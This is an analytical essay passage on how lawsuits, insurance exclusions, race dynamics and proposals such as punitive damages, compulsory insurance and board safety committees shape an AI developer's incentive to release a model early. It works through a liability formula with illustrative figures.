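Only investor suits have good statistics, and these cover every subject, not just AI. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) gives the chance of a suit, based on the pace of filings in the first half of 2026. Its *Securities Class Action Filings* review of 2025 gives the outcomes of suits filed from 2015 to 2022, and its *Securities Class Action Settlements* (2026) gives the settlement amounts. *Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes* (Bulan, Davis and Hingorani, 2026) provides the figures on derivative suits, but covers only those that accompanied a securities class action over similar facts. Nobody seems to have compiled such figures for injuries caused by AI, so the table uses the verdict against Tesla.

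| Kind of suit | Chance of a suit | Chance of success | Typical sum | Time to payment | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative suit for adopting AI too slowly | No known case | Almost none if the board considered AI | None known | None known | Directors in theory |
| Derivative suit over misconduct or neglect | Accompanied 48% of settled investor suits | At least 39 of 301 brought the company money | $9.2 million, when any money was paid | More than seven years for Meta | Mostly insurers, to the company |
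| Securities class action | 4.4% of listed companies a year | 39% settled, 54% dismissed | $20 million | 3.7 years | Insurers and the company |
| Injury suit over unsafe AI | Likely after a serious injury | Unknown for chatbots | $243 million against Tesla, now on appeal | More than six years from Tesla's crash to the verdict | The company, and its insurer if the policy covers AI |
| Negligence suit for not using AI | Low | No known win | None known | None known | The clinic or its insurer |

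If investors sue 4.4% of listed companies each year, 39% of the suits settle, and the average settlement is $56.4 million, the average listed company can expect to pay about $1 million a year in settlements, plus legal fees. The Tesla award, which is unusually large, is about 12 times the median investor settlement.

Derivative suits seldom result in large payments. Only 24% of the 164 settlements that Bulan and colleagues studied included a payment other than lawyers' fees. Where the company received no money, the shareholders' lawyers received a median of $0.8 million. But 93% of the settlements included changes in how the company is run, such as more independent directors or stronger whistleblower policies. Such changes could matter for AI. Boeing, for example, agreed in its settlement to have directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

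Directors and executives rarely pay anything themselves. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) examined the risk after outside directors of WorldCom and Enron had paid from their own pockets. Those payments led people to predict that others would become common, but they did not. In investor suits filed from 2006 to 2010, insurers paid the whole settlement in 58% of cases and part of it in another 28%, according to *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?* (Klausner, Hegland and Goforth, 2013). Officers contributed to 2% of settlements, and outside directors to none.

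Officers rarely pay towards investors' settlements, and weak evidence against them doesn't explain why. Klausner and colleagues found 65 cases in which the SEC had pursued the people investors were suing, over the same conduct. It imposed serious penalties in 60 of them, but an officer paid towards the settlement in only five of those 60. The data are old, and the pattern could change if insurers stop covering claims about AI.

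### Why investor settlements mostly move money between shareholders

When a company pays investors in a securities class action, its current shareholders bear the cost. Coffee (2006), in *Reforming the Securities Class Action*, called this a "basic circularity" and argued that these suits therefore provide little compensation and only limited deterrence of fraud.

Suppose Larkfield pays $20 million to settle an investor suit, and a pension fund that owns 10% of Larkfield suffered 10% of the class's losses. Lawyers' fees and expenses took about 27% of settlement money in 2025, according to The D&O Diary's *NERA Securities Class Action Lawsuit Filings Declined in 2025* (2026). At that rate, $14.6 million reaches the class and the fund receives $1.46 million. But the $20 million payment lowers the value of the fund's Larkfield shares by $2 million, so the settlement leaves the fund $540,000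 worse off.

Insurance spreads the cost but does not remove it, because insurers recover what they pay out through premiums, and the fund owns shares in other companies that pay those premiums. Over many years, a large fund will also sell some shares at prices inflated by a falsehood, and these gains will partly offset its losses on other shares.

A retired nurse who put her savings into Larkfield after hearing that its assistant was "thoroughly tested" has no such offsetting gains, so the settlement does compensate her, partly at the expense of people who held their shares throughout. *Shareholder Compensation as Dividend* also disputes that circularity is a fatal flaw. It compares settlements to dividends, which likewise move money from a company to its owners.

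The comparison with dividends does not answer the complaint about deterrence. The executive who made the false statement usually pays nothing, and Coffee would shift the penalties from the company to the people at fault. That would give executives a stronger reason to be honest about AI, but no reason to make it safer if they had said nothing false.

### What insurers now exclude

Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, wrote the exclusions that became available in January 2026. The broadest one for general liability policies removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and injuries such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for defamation and similar claims. Insurers choose whether to add either, so two clinics using the same assistant may have different cover.

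Directors' policies can have broader exclusions. In 2025, W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote one for directors' and officers' cover and some related policies. It excludes claims connected with the use, deployment or development of AI, including claims about a company's inadequate AI policies or its statements about AI. A company with that clause could lose cover for both an AI-washing suit and an oversight claim. Other insurers still cover such claims.

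Insurers are especially worried about many losses from a single cause. In November 2025 an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

If an insurer excludes a harm from coverage, a company that can afford the damages must pay them itself, so it has more reason to be careful. If the company can't afford them, the injured person can't collect from the insurer, and the company has little more to lose than before.

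### When it pays to release early

The illustration that follows uses invented figures for a developer of powerful AI models. It can release a model now or spend six more months testing it. If it cares only about money, it releases early when

G > p × min(sH, A)

G is what the company gains from releasing early, p is the added chance of a disaster, H is the harm a disaster would do, s is the share of that harm the law would make the company pay, and A is the value of the company's assets. If a disaster happened, the company would pay min(sH, A), the smaller of what it owes and what it has.

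Suppose G = $150 million, p = 2%, H = $50 billion, s = 10% and A = $10 billion. The expected harm is 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion. The company would owe only 10% of H, or $5 billion, in a disaster, so its expected liability is $100 million. That is less than G, so the company releases the model.

Suppose the law made it pay for all the harm, so that s is 100%. It would owe $50 billion but could pay only $10 billion. Its expected liability would rise to $200 million, more than it would gain, so it would wait. If G were $300 million instead, it would release the model even though the expected harm would be more than three times its gain.

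The last case is an example of the judgment-proof problem. In the same situation, a developer with assets of $50 billion or more would face the full $1 billion and would wait. Liability therefore restrains rich companies more than start-ups, and it may encourage a rich company to leave the riskiest work to a smaller one. A company can also put a dangerous product in a subsidiary with few assets, though a court may hold the parent responsible.

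The value of s is low partly because of what injured people have to prove. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a law professor's summary of his longer article, explains that plaintiffs in a negligence case must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current law, refraining from building or deploying the system does not count as such a precaution. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, its victims may have trouble showing that the developer was careless.

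Slow courts weaken the threat of liability further. Suppose s is 100% and G is $150 million. The company would wait, because its expected liability of $200 million is greater than G. But if the courts took four years to make it pay and it discounted future costs by 10% a year, that liability would be worth about $137 million today, and it would release the model.

Other losses can deter a company when its legal liability is too small. In the first case, if a disaster also drove away customers worth $5 billion, the company would expect to lose $200 million instead of $100 million, and it would wait. But it still cannot lose more than its $10 billion. The formula also treats the company as one decision-maker with an accurate estimate of p. A chief executive who thinks p is 0.5% when it is 2% will release the model in every case here where the company has $10 billion of assets.

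### Adding a rival

A competitor raises G, because a company that waits may lose the market as well as six months of sales. Suppose two identical developers compete for a market worth $1 billion in profit. If only one releases early, it takes the whole market and also earns the $150 million from early sales. If both release early, they split both sums equally, and if both wait, they split only the $1 billion. Each is liable for all the harm it causes, up to its $10 billion of assets, so an early release brings an expected liability of $200 million. The table gives the expected result for one developer.

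| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Company waits** | $500 million | $0 |
| **Company releases early** | $950 million | $375 million |

The company and its rival each do better by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore release early and expect $375 million each, although they would have had $500 million each if both had waited. Assuming the two models fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 4% instead of 2%.

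Before liability, the gain from speed has risen from $150 million to $575 million if the rival releases, and to $650 million if the rival waits. To make waiting the better choice in both cases, a company that caused a disaster would have to pay more than $32.5 billion, over three times what it owns. A rule requiring both companies to test for six months would work better and leave both richer. The companies might not be able to arrange this themselves, because an agreement between competitors to delay their products could break competition law.

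The result depends heavily on the assumption that the first company to release takes the whole market. If a company that released six months late could still win 47% of the market, G would be at most $180 million, and the expected liability of $200 million would make both companies wait. Some evidence from AI supports this milder assumption. OpenAI released ChatGPT months before Anthropic released Claude to the public, yet Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A late release may do more damage in Larkfield's market, because a clinic that has trained its nurses on one system is slow to change to another.

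### What published race models assume

The best-known formal model of an AI race is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Teams differ in skill, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and the less care it took, the more likely a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. The danger rises with the number of teams and with how strongly each wants to avoid losing to another. It also rises when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to give up more safety.

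*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a disaster hurts only the developers that skip precautions. These developers move faster but risk losing everything they have won. In the model, developers tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well rather than calculate their best move. In short races, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is high enough, developers take precautions without regulation. If it is low enough, society is better off when they hurry. Regulation helps only in between, where everyone would gain from precautions but nobody takes them. In longer races, society would gain under some conditions if developers took more risks.

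The two models reach different conclusions about regulation largely because they make different assumptions about who is harmed. Neither includes courts or a large group of outsiders who bear most of the harm. Adding those outsiders widens the range of risks at which companies hurry but society would rather they did not. Both models also assume a single winner, which was the assumption that mattered most in the case of the two developers.

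Askell, Brundage and Hadfield take a less mathematical approach in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treat safety as a collective action problem and ask what would make companies more willing to cooperate. Their answers include greater trust, a larger shared gain from cooperating, and a smaller loss for a company that cooperates while others do not. The last condition corresponds to the late company that keeps 47% of the market. Their paper gives more weight than the other two to lasting relationships, in which a company that races can lose its partners' trust.

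### Punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, for which the law imposes strict liability, so people are liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Applying strict liability to AI would raise s but would not solve the judgment-proof problem. As he notes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims.

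He proposes charging companies for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose that releasing the model also brings a 10% chance of a $100 million accident caused by the same weakness that could lead to the $50 billion disaster. The developer could pay only $10 billion after a disaster, leaving $40 billion of the harm unpaid. At a 2% chance of disaster, the expected unpaid harm is $800 million. If a court added $8 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the 10% chance of paying them would add the same $800 million to the company's expected liability. With ordinary damages for both events, that liability would total $1.01 billion, equal to the expected harm. The company would then wait even if G were $300 million.

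The scheme depends on smaller accidents being fairly common. If the chance of one were 0.5%, the company could still pay no more than $10 billion afterwards, so its expected liability would rise by only $50 million, from $200 million to $250 million. The company with a $300 million gain would therefore release the model. Weil concedes in his comments that the framework would work badly if AI company leaders expected few of these smaller accidents. He also sees a danger that companies would learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one, so he would make the award depend on how closely the two risks are connected.

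American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. But the Constitution also limits these awards, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few can be ten or more times the compensation. The award in the example is 80 times the compensation. At nine times, it would be $900 million and would add $90 million to the company's expected liability instead of $800 million.

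Full liability could also stop releases that would do more good than harm. Suppose getting the model six months earlier would give patients health benefits worth $1.5 billion more than they pay for it. Adding the company's $150 million and subtracting the expected harm of about $1 billion, society would gain $650 million from the early release. But the company would compare only its own $150 million with a liability of about $1 billion, and wait. The objection is strongest for a product like Larkfield's, where delay means that someone's illness goes unnoticed. It is weaker for a model that could cause a permanent catastrophe, because waiting would delay the patients' gain by only six months.

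Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers put other people at risk. A regulator could weigh the patients' $1.5 billion before deciding, which a jury in an injury case would not normally do. But the regulator would need to know p and H in advance, and the developer knows more about both.

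### Compulsory insurance

Weil also proposes that legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. In the formula, this adds the insurer's money to A. Suppose the developer must buy $20 billion of cover, s is 100%, and the insurer also estimates p at 2%. The premium will then be at least $400 million. That exceeds the $300 million gain, so the developer will wait and spend the six months making the model safer, unless it can persuade the insurer that the risk is already lower.

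The requirement would work even if small accidents were rare, because the developer would pay the premium before anything went wrong. It would also help with a chief executive who underestimates the danger, since the insurer would make its own estimate. But it would do little if s stayed at 10%, because the premium would still reflect an expected liability of $100 million.

Insurers would have to be willing to sell the cover. They have been excluding much smaller AI risks from their policies, and Anthropic told investors that the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. If nobody would sell a policy, the requirement would become a ban, even on models whose benefits outweighed their risks. An insurer might also get p wrong, since it has no record of AI catastrophes to calculate it from. If it estimated p at 0.2%, it would charge about $40 million for the $20 billion of cover.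 The developer would add the $200 million it expected to lose from its own assets and release the model for a gain of $300 million.

Governments could cap liability to make the risk insurable, as the United States did for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund, and the Act caps their total liability. A similar cap for AI would bring back the judgment-proof problem by statute, at a higher level of damages.

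### A safety committee on every board

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes amending state corporate law to require AI start-ups to have an AI safety committee on the board, modeled on the audit committee that listed companies have. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, who would recommend a compliance framework to the board and require regular audits.

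The committee would not change H or A, but it could change the board's estimate of p. Suppose the law makes the developer pay for as much of the harm as it can afford, and its gain from speed is $150 million. Directors who put p at 0.5% expect to lose $50 million, so they release the model. If an audit convinces them that p is 2%, they expect to lose $200 million, so they wait. The committee might also find a cheap repair that reduces p itself. Its records could raise s slightly, because injured people could use them to prove what the company knew.

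Fan and Nguyen admit that the committee would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but they think safety justifies the expense. Finding independent members could be harder than funding the committee. They suggest publishing a list of willing researchers, but they also describe start-up investing as a world where everyone knows everyone. A safety expert who hopes to join other boards, or whose laboratory depends on a developer's grants, may not be very independent.

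The more serious weakness is that the committee would advise a board that still worked for the company's benefit. With a gain of $300 million and an expected liability of $200 million, the board would learn from an accurate report on p that releasing the model was profitable. Fan and Nguyen do not propose to let the committee stop a release, although OpenAI's foundation has already given its own safety committee that power. A committee with that power could make the developer wait despite the $300 million gain, but if the law required such a committee only of start-ups, their larger rivals could release first.
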